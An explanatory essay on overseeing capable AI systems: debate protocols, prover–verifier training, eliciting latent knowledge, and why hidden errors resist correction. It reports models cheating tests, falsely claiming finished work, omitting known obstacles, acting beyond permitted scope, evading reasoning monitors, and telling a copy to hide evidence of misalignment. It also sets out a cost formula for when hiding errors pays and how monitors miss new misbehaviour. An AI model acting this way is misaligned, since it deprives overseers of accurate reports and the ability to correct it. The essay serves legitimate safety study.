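The search through 1,024 steps works only if the opponent can tell in each round which half contains the error. In 2020 Beth Barnes described the case where it can't, known as the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw that neither debater can locate. The opponent can only guess where to look, so a judge who inspects one step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the flaw. Otherwise, the judge sees a sound step and may accept a false conclusion.

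This can happen even when both debaters know that the conclusion is false. For example, a quick test can show that the product of two enormous primes isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater can still claim that the number is prime and divide that claim into parts, saying that it has no factor in the first range of numbers, none in the second, and so on. The opponent knows that one part must be false, but can't say which without finding a factor, which is impractical for a number this large.

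A judge could run the quick test for primes, but many other questions have no such shortcut. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that obfuscated arguments arose in earlier experiments without anyone designing them.

In 2024, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published one solution, which makes debaters write out the entire argument in a form that people could judge. For a large program, that means explaining how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. This protects an honest debater but loses much of the efficiency that made debate attractive.

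### Prover–estimator debate

In prover–estimator debate, introduced in June 2025, the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One system, the prover, answers the question and divides its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that the answer is right and then a probability for each subclaim. The prover chooses one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. The debaters repeat this process on that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

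The prover gains points if it correctly identifies the direction of the estimator's error and loses points if it doesn't. In the last round, the scoring compares the estimator's probability with the person's judgement. In earlier rounds, it compares the estimator's probability for a claim with the probability implied by its estimates for the claim's parts. The prover also receives a bonus at the start that depends on how closely its answer agrees with the estimator's first estimate.

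Suppose again that a false argument has 1,000 steps and a single flaw that nobody can locate. The estimator can give the conclusion a probability of zero and each step a probability of 99.9 per cent. To gain points, the prover has to find a step where this estimate is wrong, so it picks one at random and claims that 99.9 per cent is too low. In 999 cases out of 1,000, the step is sound and the prover gains 0.001 points. Once in 1,000 it has picked the flawed step, and it loses 0.999. Its average gain is

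0.999 × 0.001 − 0.001 × 0.999 = 0

The prover also gets no starting bonus, because the estimator gave the prover's answer a probability of zero. The prover therefore gains nothing by obfuscating its argument.

Suppose instead that the argument is sound and all 1,000 steps are correct, but a dishonest estimator again gives each one a 99.9 per cent chance of being correct and claims that the conclusion is false. Each estimate is wrong by only 0.001, so an honest prover can gain very little by exposing these errors. The protocol can't distinguish this argument from the flawed one, and it is designed to reject both.

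### Arguments that survive small errors

An honest prover therefore needs an argument whose conclusion doesn't depend on every step being exactly right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call such an argument stable. If each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes must be no more than

ρ × ε

where ρ is a number that measures how delicate the argument is. For a chain of 1,000 steps that must all hold, ρ is 1,000. If each step has a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong, the conclusion could be certain to fail, because each possible error might occur in a different case.

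Evidence from many sources can be much more stable. Suppose 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works. At least 50 of the 200 would have to be wrong to remove that majority, which gives a ρ of 4. If each study has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that the majority disappears is at most 4 per cent.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win if it has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim correctly. An honest estimator can also stop a dishonest prover from winning, even if the dishonest prover uses an unstable argument. Instability therefore leads the protocol to reject good arguments rather than accept bad ones. The guarantee against dishonest provers applies on average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular question.

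The proof leaves two practical problems. First, the estimator must consider every combination of true and false subclaims in a round, and the proof's upper bound on the computation this takes grows very quickly with the number of subclaims. The bound includes a factor of 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so a long argument would have to be split into many rounds with a few subclaims in each. Second, the proof shows that a good estimator exists, but its procedure for constructing one requires the right answers. Developers would have to find the estimator by ordinary training, and nobody has proved that training would succeed.

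An earlier preprint defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in its main theorem. Three of the researchers credited on the July 2026 version found and fixed the error.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026) extends the theory of stability. The language-model experiments it cites date from 2023 and 2024, before the prover–estimator protocol appeared. The case for the protocol is still mainly mathematical. A natural next test would be to train models on flawed arguments in which neither side can locate the flaw, and see whether human judges reject those arguments.

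### Training systems to write checkable answers

Another way to help the judge is to change how the system writes its answers. In prover–verifier training, a strong model, the prover, writes solutions to problems whose answers the developers know, and a weaker model, the verifier, predicts whether each solution is correct. Developers reward the verifier for accurate predictions and the prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepts. They can also train a prover to write wrong solutions that the verifier accepts, so that the verifier learns from convincing errors. Kirchner and colleagues used this kind of training in 2024 to make language models' solutions easier to follow and check.

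The verifier keeps learning from correct answers, unlike the fixed judge in Zhou's experiments, whose miss rate rose as the model trained against it. But this training requires problems with known answers, and developers must hope the model will still write clearly on problems without them.

Training a model to give clearer answers can also make it less accurate. Suppose one way of solving problems gets 90 out of 100 right, but the verifier can follow only 60 of the correct solutions. Another way gets 75 right, and the verifier can follow 70 of them. Training that rewards correct solutions the verifier can follow would favour the second way, even though it lowers accuracy from 90 to 75 per cent. Users who intend to check each answer may prefer this, but those who just want the right answer as often as possible will not.

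*Trust but Verify* (2026) uses provers and verifiers without training them. One commercial model defends its answer to another, and the exchange helps decide whether to rely on the answer or withhold it. The experiments cover only multiple-choice questions in English and assume that the prover honestly defends the answer it judges best. A prover that tried to mislead the verifier could defeat the method, as could two models that colluded. If the verifier lacks knowledge of the subject, the exchange may make wrong answers look more trustworthy than right ones.

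*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* makes a person the verifier and allows for the person's mistakes. Its guarantees depend on how often a properly done check would pass a false claim and how often the person does the check wrong. If these rates are at most 30 and 10 per cent in every round, whatever happened in earlier rounds, a false claim has at most a 40 per cent chance of surviving one round and at most about a 1 per cent chance of surviving five (0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01). If the person misunderstands the subject in the same way every time, the 10 per cent limit no longer holds, and further rounds may add no protection.

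### What if the human judgements are wrong?

All these methods eventually rely on a person's judgement or on answers already known. The mathematical results on debate treat human judgements as correct by definition. So if nearly everyone would wrongly accept a certain kind of statistical argument, a debate can follow the rules perfectly and still reach a false conclusion.

Supporters can reply that a narrow question is easier to judge than a broad one. People are far less likely to be wrong about which version of a library a company runs than about whether a large program is safe. This holds when a debate ends in plain facts. But debates about the safety of a new AI system may end in questions such as whether a test resembles real use closely enough, and people may judge those just as badly as the original question.

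Correct answers to the small questions still have to be combined. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that debate and similar methods will work for assessing the safety of AI systems, because these methods have no good way to combine pieces of evidence whose uncertainties are linked. Irving is one of the paper's four authors, so the criticism comes partly from within the field.

Suppose a system is safe only if ten subclaims are all true, and a judge correctly gives each one a 95 per cent chance. If the subclaims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. It could be 95 per cent if they all depend on one shared assumption, and it is 50 per cent if only one of them can be false at a time. The judge has assessed every subclaim correctly but still can't tell whether the system is probably safe or just as likely to be unsafe.

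Prover–estimator debate partly addresses this problem, because the estimator has to give probabilities for combinations of subclaims and so can account for links between subclaims in the same round. Stability also limits the damage from links between subclaims. In the example of the 300 drug studies, if each study has at most a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of losing the majority is at most 4 per cent, however their errors are connected.

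This protection disappears if the studies share a serious weakness. Suppose all 200 favourable studies used the same blood test, which has a 20 per cent chance of being invalid. Each study then has at least a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, and the upper limit on the chance of losing the majority rises from 4 to 80 per cent, which is too high to be of much use. If nobody suspects the blood test, the estimator may still rate each study as 99 per cent reliable.

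Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest combining debate with other methods. For example, debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and leave only less exact ones to human judgement. They also want protocols that reduce the effect of systematic human errors and stop debaters from hiding information in their subclaims. They warn that a full safety argument based on debate still has many gaps.

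Bowkis and colleagues see one main alternative: training systems on tasks that people can judge and relying on them to do equally well on tasks that people can't. This avoids having to judge the hard tasks during training, but it gives developers no direct way to check whether the training worked. They would have to predict how a system behaves on hard tasks from how it behaves on easier ones.

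## Could a capable system mislead people about its own errors?

Someone who can't check a piece of work could ask the system that produced it whether anything is wrong. The system may have information about its work that no reviewer would have time to find, so a truthful answer would be useful. But the system might give a false answer for several different reasons, which people often confuse.

### Three reasons for a false report

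Suppose a company asks an AI agent to repair its payroll program and run the program's 300 tests. The agent replies that everything now works, but the program then pays some employees the wrong amount.

An agent may make an error without recognising it. For example, it may use last year's tax rates when nothing in its internal calculations represents the fact that they are out of date, so it has no known error to disclose.

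Alternatively, the agent may have detected the twelve test failures but falsely reported success because reporting success had earned more reward in training than admitting failure. Training on human approval can produce this habit without giving the agent any further aim.

Or the agent may be using strategic deception, hiding the twelve failures because this serves one of its goals. For example, it might aim to keep its access to the company's computers, and predict that the company would withdraw that access if it learned of the failures.

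The company would need a different remedy in each case. If the agent hasn't recognised its error, an outside check could find it, such as comparing a few payslips with the official tax rates. If training has rewarded false reports, developers can change it so that an honest account of twelve failures is rewarded more than a false claim of success. This may not stop strategic deception, because an agent that values its access more than the reward would still have a reason to hide the failures. Punishing the lies that people catch might even teach it to lie in ways they can't detect. Until developers had found and removed the goal behind the deception, the company would have to limit what the agent can do and monitor it in ways that don't depend on its cooperation.

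Asking the agent about its errors can't reveal those it hasn't recognised. It can help with rewarded false reports and strategic deception, where the agent has something to disclose, but only if the agent answers truthfully. If 60 of 100 false reports come from unrecognised errors, even an honest agent would disclose only the other 40. The company might expose the error by telling the agent to look up the tax rates again, but that would be a new check rather than a disclosure. A more capable agent would probably notice more of its own mistakes, so honesty should become more valuable as systems improve.

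The company receives the same message in all three cases. To distinguish rewarded false reports from strategic deception, developers can start rewarding the agent for admitting failure. If the false reports stop, the old reward was probably the cause. If they continue, strategic deception becomes more likely.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Latent knowledge is information that a system uses but does not report. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine developers who train a model to predict what cameras and other sensors will show, then use it to search for actions whose predicted results look good. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is happening. The model may represent the tampering in order to predict the pictures, but people who see only the pictures will not know about it. The problem is how to train the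 model to report the tampering.

An obvious approach is to ask the model questions people can already answer and reward correct replies. The model might then learn to report what it represents internally, but it might instead learn to predict what a person watching the camera footage would believe. Both strategies give the same answers while the cameras work properly, so the rewards don't favour honesty. The answers differ only when tampering with the cameras has fooled people, and then nobody knows which answer to reward.

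Mistakes in the training answers can make an honest model score lower than one that predicts what people believe. Suppose people label 10,000 scenes and get 50 wrong because someone tampered with a camera. A model that always reports the truth would score 9,950, while one that predicts people's beliefs would score 10,000. Developers could add scenes in which they secretly tampered with the cameras, and label those correctly. A model that predicted what ordinary viewers believe would get these scenes wrong. But it could still learn to predict what the developers know, and it would then fail to report tampering they had missed.

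It is also unclear how far AI systems have definite beliefs to report. Information about a failed test might affect one part of a model's calculations but not another. The question of what the model "really" knows would then have no simple answer.

### The argument for strategic deception

The argument that a capable system would strategically hide its errors has three premises: the system has a goal that hiding an error would serve, it knows enough about how people check its outputs to hide the error, and it expects to gain by doing so.

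A simple formula expresses the expected gain. Let *m* be the checker's miss rate, *G* what the system gains if the error stays hidden, *C* what it loses if the checker finds the error, and *D* what it gains by disclosing it. Hiding is worth more on average than disclosing if

mG − (1 − m)C > D

If a system gains 10 points for hiding an error successfully, loses 40 for being caught and gets nothing for disclosing it, hiding has the higher expected score once reviewers miss more than 80 per cent of hidden errors. Raising the reward for disclosure to 5 points moves that threshold to 90 per cent. A system could therefore be honest under good supervision but start hiding errors when supervision worsens, even if its goals stay the same. If errors become harder to catch as systems improve, the incentive to hide them grows.

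There is little evidence that current systems have hidden goals of their own. *Reward Hacking* summarises the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document in which Anthropic describes the model and its safety tests. Anthropic found no sign of unexpected coherent goals and no clear case of deceptive action unrelated to the task. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also reported no new concerning alignment properties.

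However, a strong drive to finish the assigned task might be enough for the argument to hold, even without a hidden or long-term goal. The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity scenarios. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model sometimes created fake identities to deceive software developers. The model also sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope and then went ahead, for example because it considered the action harmless. It deceived in pursuit of a goal, but its targets were simulated outsiders, not people checking its work for errors. The tests also ran without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have recognised the simulation.

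More evidence supports the premise that systems know how people check them. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming, looked for written signs that models suspected they were in an alignment test. It found clear signs in 22.1 per cent of samples from GPT-5.5, compared with 17.3 per cent for an early version of GPT-5.4 and 11.7 per cent for an early version of GPT-5.3 Codex. OpenAI published these figures in its system card for GPT-5.5, and they exclude any suspicion the models did not put into words. But to hide errors reliably, a system would need to predict which ones the examiner will miss, which is harder than recognising a test.

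Apollo also tested whether GPT-5.5 would hide its abilities when it had an incentive to. In one test the model stood to benefit by scoring below 50 per cent, but it scored 99.6 per cent. It was the first OpenAI model that did not deliberately underperform on any task in one category of these tests. However, in 52 per cent of the samples with the incentive, the model showed signs of recognising an alignment test, and in some it explicitly identified a test of deception. This weakens the result as evidence against the argument, because a deceptive model trying to pass would also have scored well.

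### False reports of finished work

Apollo also ran the test in which GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible programming task in 29 per cent of samples, compared with 7 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 10 per cent for GPT-5.3 Codex. Apollo's other tests also looked for covert action, which it defines as strategically misrepresenting, omitting or concealing important information. GPT-5.5 did not act deceptively in any of them.

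This pattern best fits a model that was rewarded for false reports. On an impossible task, a model can report success only by making a false claim, so a habit of reporting success would show up there first. A model with a hidden goal might have been expected to deceive in some of the other tests too. Some of the false claims could be errors the model didn't recognise, such as thinking a faulty program worked, although Apollo describes the model as lying.

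The 45 per cent that Bowkis and colleagues cite for Claude Opus 4.7 is how often the model tried to cheat the tests on such tasks. A model that alters a test and openly reports doing so has cheated without deceiving anyone, so the figure shows how strongly the model pursued a passing result, but not how often it misled a user.

Models may also cheat because they misunderstand what the user wants. Anthropic tested this by adding an instruction not to cheat. The results below are from *Reward Hacking*.

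| Impossible task | Model | Cheated without the instruction | Cheated with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Programming | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Operating a computer | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Operating a computer | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

Telling Mythos Preview not to cheat nearly halved its cheating on programming tasks, so misunderstanding probably explains part of it. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining 20 per cent rate well, which fits a habit of doing whatever earned reward. Opus 4.6 cheated more on the computer tasks when told not to, so clearer instructions don't reliably prevent cheating.

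In June 2026, METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reported that it had detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up (METR, 2026). In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR estimates the length of programming task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. A checker that accepted all the cheating would therefore have overrated the model more than twentyfold.

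Most of this cheating fits the same explanation as GPT-5.5's false claims. METR also found that the model concealed misbehaviour, and OpenAI told METR of attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. Of the findings here, these incidents come closest to strategic deception about a system's own faults, but they don't establish it, because a model might conceal cheating simply to keep the reward. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, but METR wrote that this did not change its conclusions.

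### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

A model's false reports about its own work later contributed to OpenAI's decision to cancel a release. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September 2026 that the company was scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks on its own. But Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that it did not always tell users honestly what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and at times used outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

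Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and avoiding laziness when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy. Training that rewards persistence and finished work could easily reward false claims of completion too, so the most natural explanation is that the model was rewarded for false reports. Strategic deception would also fit Jain's description, which covers what the model did but not why.

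According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI will keep the same base model, look for the root cause and use reinforcement learning to reward correct behaviour. This remedy suits false reports that the model learned to make because training rewarded them. If the model were instead deceiving people strategically, the same training might make it honest only where it predicted that OpenAI would check.

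A related fault appeared in the models OpenAI released in November. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that both new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". If the models had detected these obstacles, they failed to report them rather than failing to recognise them. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this fault, which the company calls "blocker deception", in a separate section.

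### Training a model to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a test of rewarding models for admitting their faults. A version of GPT-5 Thinking gives its usual answer and then, when asked, a separate confession. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A second model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's researchers, who compare the method to an anonymous tip line where the model can report itself and be rewarded for it, without losing any reward it earned by misbehaving.

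In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put a word count after each sentence, as if to prove it had complied. It marked the first sentence as 12 words, but it has 11. In its confession, the model admitted that it had not met the requirement.

On tests that OpenAI designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4 per cent of cases. The share of violations that it failed to confess is a different figure, which depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be 11 per cent if the model broke its instructions in 40 per cent of cases, and 44 per cent if it broke them in only 10 per cent.

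Another experiment deliberately used a weak model to judge both the answers and the confessions. The model in training learned to exploit this judge, so its answers scored better with the judge but worse with a stronger evaluator. But its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all of its violations. OpenAI thinks this happened because it is generally easier to produce a truthful account backed by evidence than a false one that satisfies the judge.

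These results are good evidence that changing a model's rewards can expose false reports that were being rewarded. Almost all the missed confessions came from cases where the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise it had made a mistake. Training for honesty can't reveal those errors, and OpenAI notes that confessions do not prevent bad behaviour.

It is much less clear whether confessions would work against strategic deception. Some of the tests tried to provoke scheming, but a system with a strong goal of its own might lose more by confessing than it would gain from the reward. OpenAI's explanation also depends on the judge being able to tell a truthful account from a false one. This is most difficult on tasks that are hard to supervise, where people would most need an honest confession. OpenAI called the work a proof of concept and used relatively little data and computing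 power.

### How much written reasoning reveals

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can help distinguish the three cases. If the payroll agent writes that twelve tests are still failing and then reports success, it has not made an unrecognised error. If it also writes, before reporting, that the company would withdraw its access after learning of the failures, strategic deception becomes more likely.

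OpenAI measures how much a second model, called a monitor, can infer about a first model's behaviour from the first model's reasoning. In the tests of GPT-5.5, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only the model's actions and final answers. They also generally did better when the reasoning was longer.

But a model's reasoning can leave out something that influenced its answer. In one test, GPT-5.5 answered medical questions that included the patient's own guess at the diagnosis. It discussed these guesses warily and did not visibly use them as evidence, so the monitor reasonably concluded that they had played no part. Across many cases, though, the model was more likely to choose a diagnosis when the patient had guessed it. The omission may not have been deliberate, since a model need not represent everything that influences it.

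OpenAI also measures whether models can control their reasoning when asked, for example by avoiding certain words. A model that can't do this may also be unable to disguise its reasoning from a monitor. When the reasoning ran to 50,000 characters, GPT-5.5 followed such instructions 0.2 per cent of the time, compared with 0.3 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 0.5 per cent for GPT-5.2.

By November 2026, OpenAI had found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. These tests show that the model can evade monitors, but they don't measure how often it does so in ordinary work. thezvi expects such monitoring to soon have little value where it matters most, but accepts that monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape if they have access to both the model's reasoning and its actions.

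### Counting only the deceptions that people catch

GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt, and OpenAI's monitoring caught incidents that the company then shared with METR. METR found that reassuring, as a sign that OpenAI would also detect more serious tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. METR also approves of OpenAI's policy of not penalising models during training for what they write in their reasoning, because doing so could teach them to hide their intentions.

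Nobody can count the deceptions that succeeded. As with errors in general, a monitor that catches fewer incidents may only be missing more of them. METR says it might become more concerned if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they could have learned to avoid detection.

The reply is weaker for false reports of finished work, because testers can set impossible tasks and count how often a system claims to have finished them. Strategic deception is harder to count, because a system that engages in it has a reason to behave well whenever it suspects it is being tested. A low count is therefore only weak evidence that strategic deception is rare, and no evidence that it is common.

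OpenAI has estimated how well its monitor for programming agents would detect unfamiliar misbehaviour. The monitor rates each case from 0 to 4, and people mainly review cases rated 3 or 4. On 21 real transcripts that OpenAI had labelled level 3, the monitor gave a rating of at least 3 in 97.6 per cent of its attempts. OpenAI then removed the description of each kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, to simulate unanticipated misbehaviour. The monitor still rated 95 per cent of level 3 cases at 2 or higher, but it rated fewer than half at 3, so more than half could miss the main human review even when the monitor had detected a problem. OpenAI was developing further stages of monitoring to bring such cases to people's attention.

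In December 2026, OpenAI described a broader approach that combines fixed tests, monitoring of real work and AI agents that search for misbehaviour. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* explains that fixed tests cover only known risks, and that models can recognise test patterns and adjust their answers to score well. The agents can find new faults, but their results don't show how often those faults occur in real use. OpenAI also found that models that reasoned more about how they were being evaluated followed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests, so models that recognise tests do not always behave worse outside them.

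## Why do undetected errors make correction hard?

To correct a faulty system, people notice that something is wrong, find the cause, fix it, and check whether the fix worked. If it didn't, they try again. For example, if a payroll program taxes overtime twice, an employee complains about a payslip, a programmer finds and rewrites the faulty line, and the next month's payslips show whether the new line is right.

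Now suppose the program pays slightly too little into a pension fund, and no payslip shows the amount. Nobody complains, so nobody looks for a cause. When a retired employee finally complains, the complaint is about the pension and gives no hint that the payroll program is at fault. The fund may top up that one pension while the error in the program remains. Even if a programmer rewrites the faulty line, a year without complaints is little evidence that the repair worked, because there were no complaints in the years before it either.

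### A processor that got one calculation wrong

Large computing companies have had to correct errors like this in their hardware. Silent data corruption occurs when a processor calculates something wrongly and gives no warning. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes a case at Facebook, now Meta. A program calculated each compressed file's size before expanding it and skipped any file whose size was zero. On one machine, a single core (a part of a processor that runs instructions by itself) always returned 0 for the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³, which is 156. For 1.1⁵² it correctly returned 142. When a file's size depended on the wrong value, the program treated the file as empty and never wrote it to the database.

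Engineers noticed missing files before they knew of any miscalculation. An application had failed because it could not recover files on its list, and the system that searches Facebook's data had reported a critical loss. The faulty machine's logs showed nothing wrong. Several engineering teams recorded every step on every machine until they had traced the problem to one machine, where the errors still came and went. When they limited the program to a single thread, core 59 failed every time on the same values. They then cut a 430,000-line listing of machine instructions to 60 lines that reproduced the fault.

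Dixit and colleagues write that tracing one such error can take months. Facebook found hundreds of faulty processors by testing hundreds of thousands of machines.

Google reported the same problem in *Cores that don't count* (2021), which calls the faulty cores "mercurial". *Unreliability At Scale* (2021), a blog post that quotes the paper, gives Google's estimate as a few mercurial cores per several thousand machines. Some of Google's errors appeared after programmers made a correct change to a basic software library. The change made servers rely more on some rarely used instructions that a few cores carried out wrongly. An engineer looking for the cause could easily have blamed the new code.

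Another core encrypted data wrongly and made the matching mistake when decrypting, so data encrypted and decrypted on that core came back intact. Any other machine that tried to decrypt the data got gibberish. A test that ran both steps on the faulty core would have passed.

Engineers now expect such faults. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) write that processors are "no longer entirely reliable". *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compares training on healthy machines with training on faulty ones that a cloud provider had taken out of service. Most of the disturbances were small, though some caused visible spikes in the training loss, a measure of how badly the model is doing. The faults could also lead a model to settle on different weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and nobody would notice that without a healthy training run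 to compare.

New methods try to catch the faults during training. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) describes a method that flags suspicious updates to a model and recomputes the latest training step. It worked well on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. *TrainSDC* (2026) tests another detector by injecting faults into two small models. The detector caught 71 per cent of the faults in one and 63 per cent in the other, with one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps. It caught at least 78 per cent of faults that altered 100,000 numbers, but fewer than half of those that altered only ten.

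Recomputing a step helps only if the second calculation is correct. Core 59 would have returned 0 again, so the repeat has to run on a different core. Checking AI judgements is often harder, because the people checking can't work out the right answer themselves, as Facebook's engineers could for 1.1⁵³.

### How the damage grows

While an error stays hidden, other work comes to depend on it. Suppose three later papers use each result. A wrong result then affects 3 papers after one round and 120 (3 + 9 + 27 + 81) after four. Once the mistake is found, correcting the original paper may be quick, but someone also has to work out which of the 120 later papers still hold. If AI agents complete a round in a week instead of a year, the error reaches all 120 papers in four weeks.

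Flawed judgements can also become training data. In an invented example, each generation of a system adds mistakes equal to 2 per cent of the judgements used to train the next, and reviewers remove some of the mistakes left from earlier generations. If they remove half of these each time, the total settles at 4 per cent, because removing half leaves 2 per cent and the next generation adds another 2. If they remove only a tenth, it settles at 20 per cent, and if they can't recognise the mistakes at all, it keeps rising. Random mistakes do less harm than these figures suggest, since a model that learns from many examples tends to average them out, but it will learn a mistake that reviewers make every time.

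Developers may even remove the signals that would have prompted them to correct errors. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), John Wentworth gives the example of a software executive who rewards programmers for reducing the error messages on a dashboard. The programmers fix some faults, but they also stop their code from reporting others, so customers still have problems that the executive no longer sees. Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same effect and calls it "uniquely terrible" for that reason. Zhou's experiments partly support this, since judges missed a larger share of a model's errors after it was trained on their approval, although such training can also remove many errors.

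### When one generation certifies the next

The damage could be greatest if AI systems help decide whether their successors are safe, as in the plan for alignment research that Bowkis and colleagues examine. The plan's supporters hope that if each agent is only slightly more capable than the last, each can assess the next, all the way up to systems far more capable than people.

If each assessment had a 98 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, ten in a row would all be right about 82 per cent of the time. The real figure could be lower, because an agent that developers had wrongly cleared might sabotage the assessment of its successor. It could be higher if one faulty method caused most of the mistakes, since the assessments would then tend to be right or wrong together. A later assessment might also uncover an earlier mistake in time to correct it.

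Bowkis and colleagues argue that scientists' individual judgements are often poor, but science progresses because researchers build on ideas, find out which ones fail, and revise them. This works well in physics, where many ideas are easy to test, and less well in psychology, where results are harder to confirm. They think it could fail for AI safety. If a dangerous system is wrongly assessed as safe, developers may discover the mistake only after they have deployed the system and it has done catastrophic harm. They would then have no chance to revise the assessment, so it has to be right the first time.

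That conclusion depends on the first serious mistake being impossible to undo. Developers can withdraw a system that misbehaves in a minor way and learn from the failure. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, because the models state their intentions in their written reasoning or act in obviously deceptive ways. The argument therefore applies fully only once a system is capable enough to resist withdrawal or to cause irreversible harm before anyone acts. Developers can collect a great deal of evidence before then, but all of it will come from weaker systems, and they may not know which generation will be the first to pose that danger.

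### How many clean checks show that errors are rare?

Confirming that a repair worked can take thousands of checks. Suppose reviewers check randomly chosen answers and find no errors. If the system were wrong once in 1,000 answers, the chance that *n* answers would all be right is 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent at 2,995 answers. Reviewers therefore need about 3,000 checks without an error before they can say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000.

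This assumes that they recognise every error they see. If they recognise only 30 per cent, they would find errors in 0.3 of every 1,000 answers and would need about 10,000 clean checks to reach the same conclusion.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean checks needed if reviewers catch every error | If they catch 30% | If they catch 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
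| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

At 50 minutes each, 10,000 checks would take one person more than four working years. Reviewers who wrongly believe that they catch every error would stop after 3,000, having ruled out only error rates above about 1 in 300. If they can't recognise a kind of error at all, they can't learn how common it is from any number of clean checks.

Showing that a fix improved a system is harder still. Suppose a fix halves the error rate, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. Even if reviewers caught every error, they would have to check about 47,000 answers from each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement with a standard statistical test.

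Data storage has a similar problem. *Unreliability At Scale* considers a storage system meant to have a 50% chance of keeping a petabyte (a million gigabytes) unchanged for a century. Confirming within one year that the system meets this requirement would cost about 1,000 times as much as the system itself.

### The "verification tax"

Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, makes the stronger claim that better models are harder to audit. The paper concerns calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. For example, a well-calibrated model is right nine times in ten when it gives its answers a 90 per cent chance of being right. Suppose auditors have *m* answers with known ground truth from a model whose error rate is ε. Wang calculates that the smallest calibration error they can reliably measure is roughly

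(Lε / m)^(1/3)

where L describes how sharply the calibration error can change as the model's confidence changes.

To measure a model's calibration to within its error rate ε, auditors need about L/ε² answers. If L is 1, and ignoring constant factors, that is 10,000 answers for a model that is wrong once in 100 and a million for one that is wrong once in 1,000. Wang also finds that auditors need fewer answers, about 1/ε, if they choose which confidence levels to test instead of taking answers as they come. That is about 100 answers for the first model and 1,000 for the second.

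The basic point is sound, since rare events take large samples to measure. But auditing becomes harder only if the target uncertainty shrinks as the model improves. With the same number of answers, the formula gives a smaller uncertainty for the better model. Most users also care more about how often a model is wrong than about its calibration, and accuracy is easier to measure. On a set of 14,042 exam-style questions, Wang puts the smallest measurable difference in calibration at 4.7 times that in accuracy.

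Wang also proves that in the worst case, a judge without ground truth can't tell a well-calibrated model from a badly calibrated one. The proof in effect assumes that the judge has no idea of the right answers, but a capable judge knows many of them.

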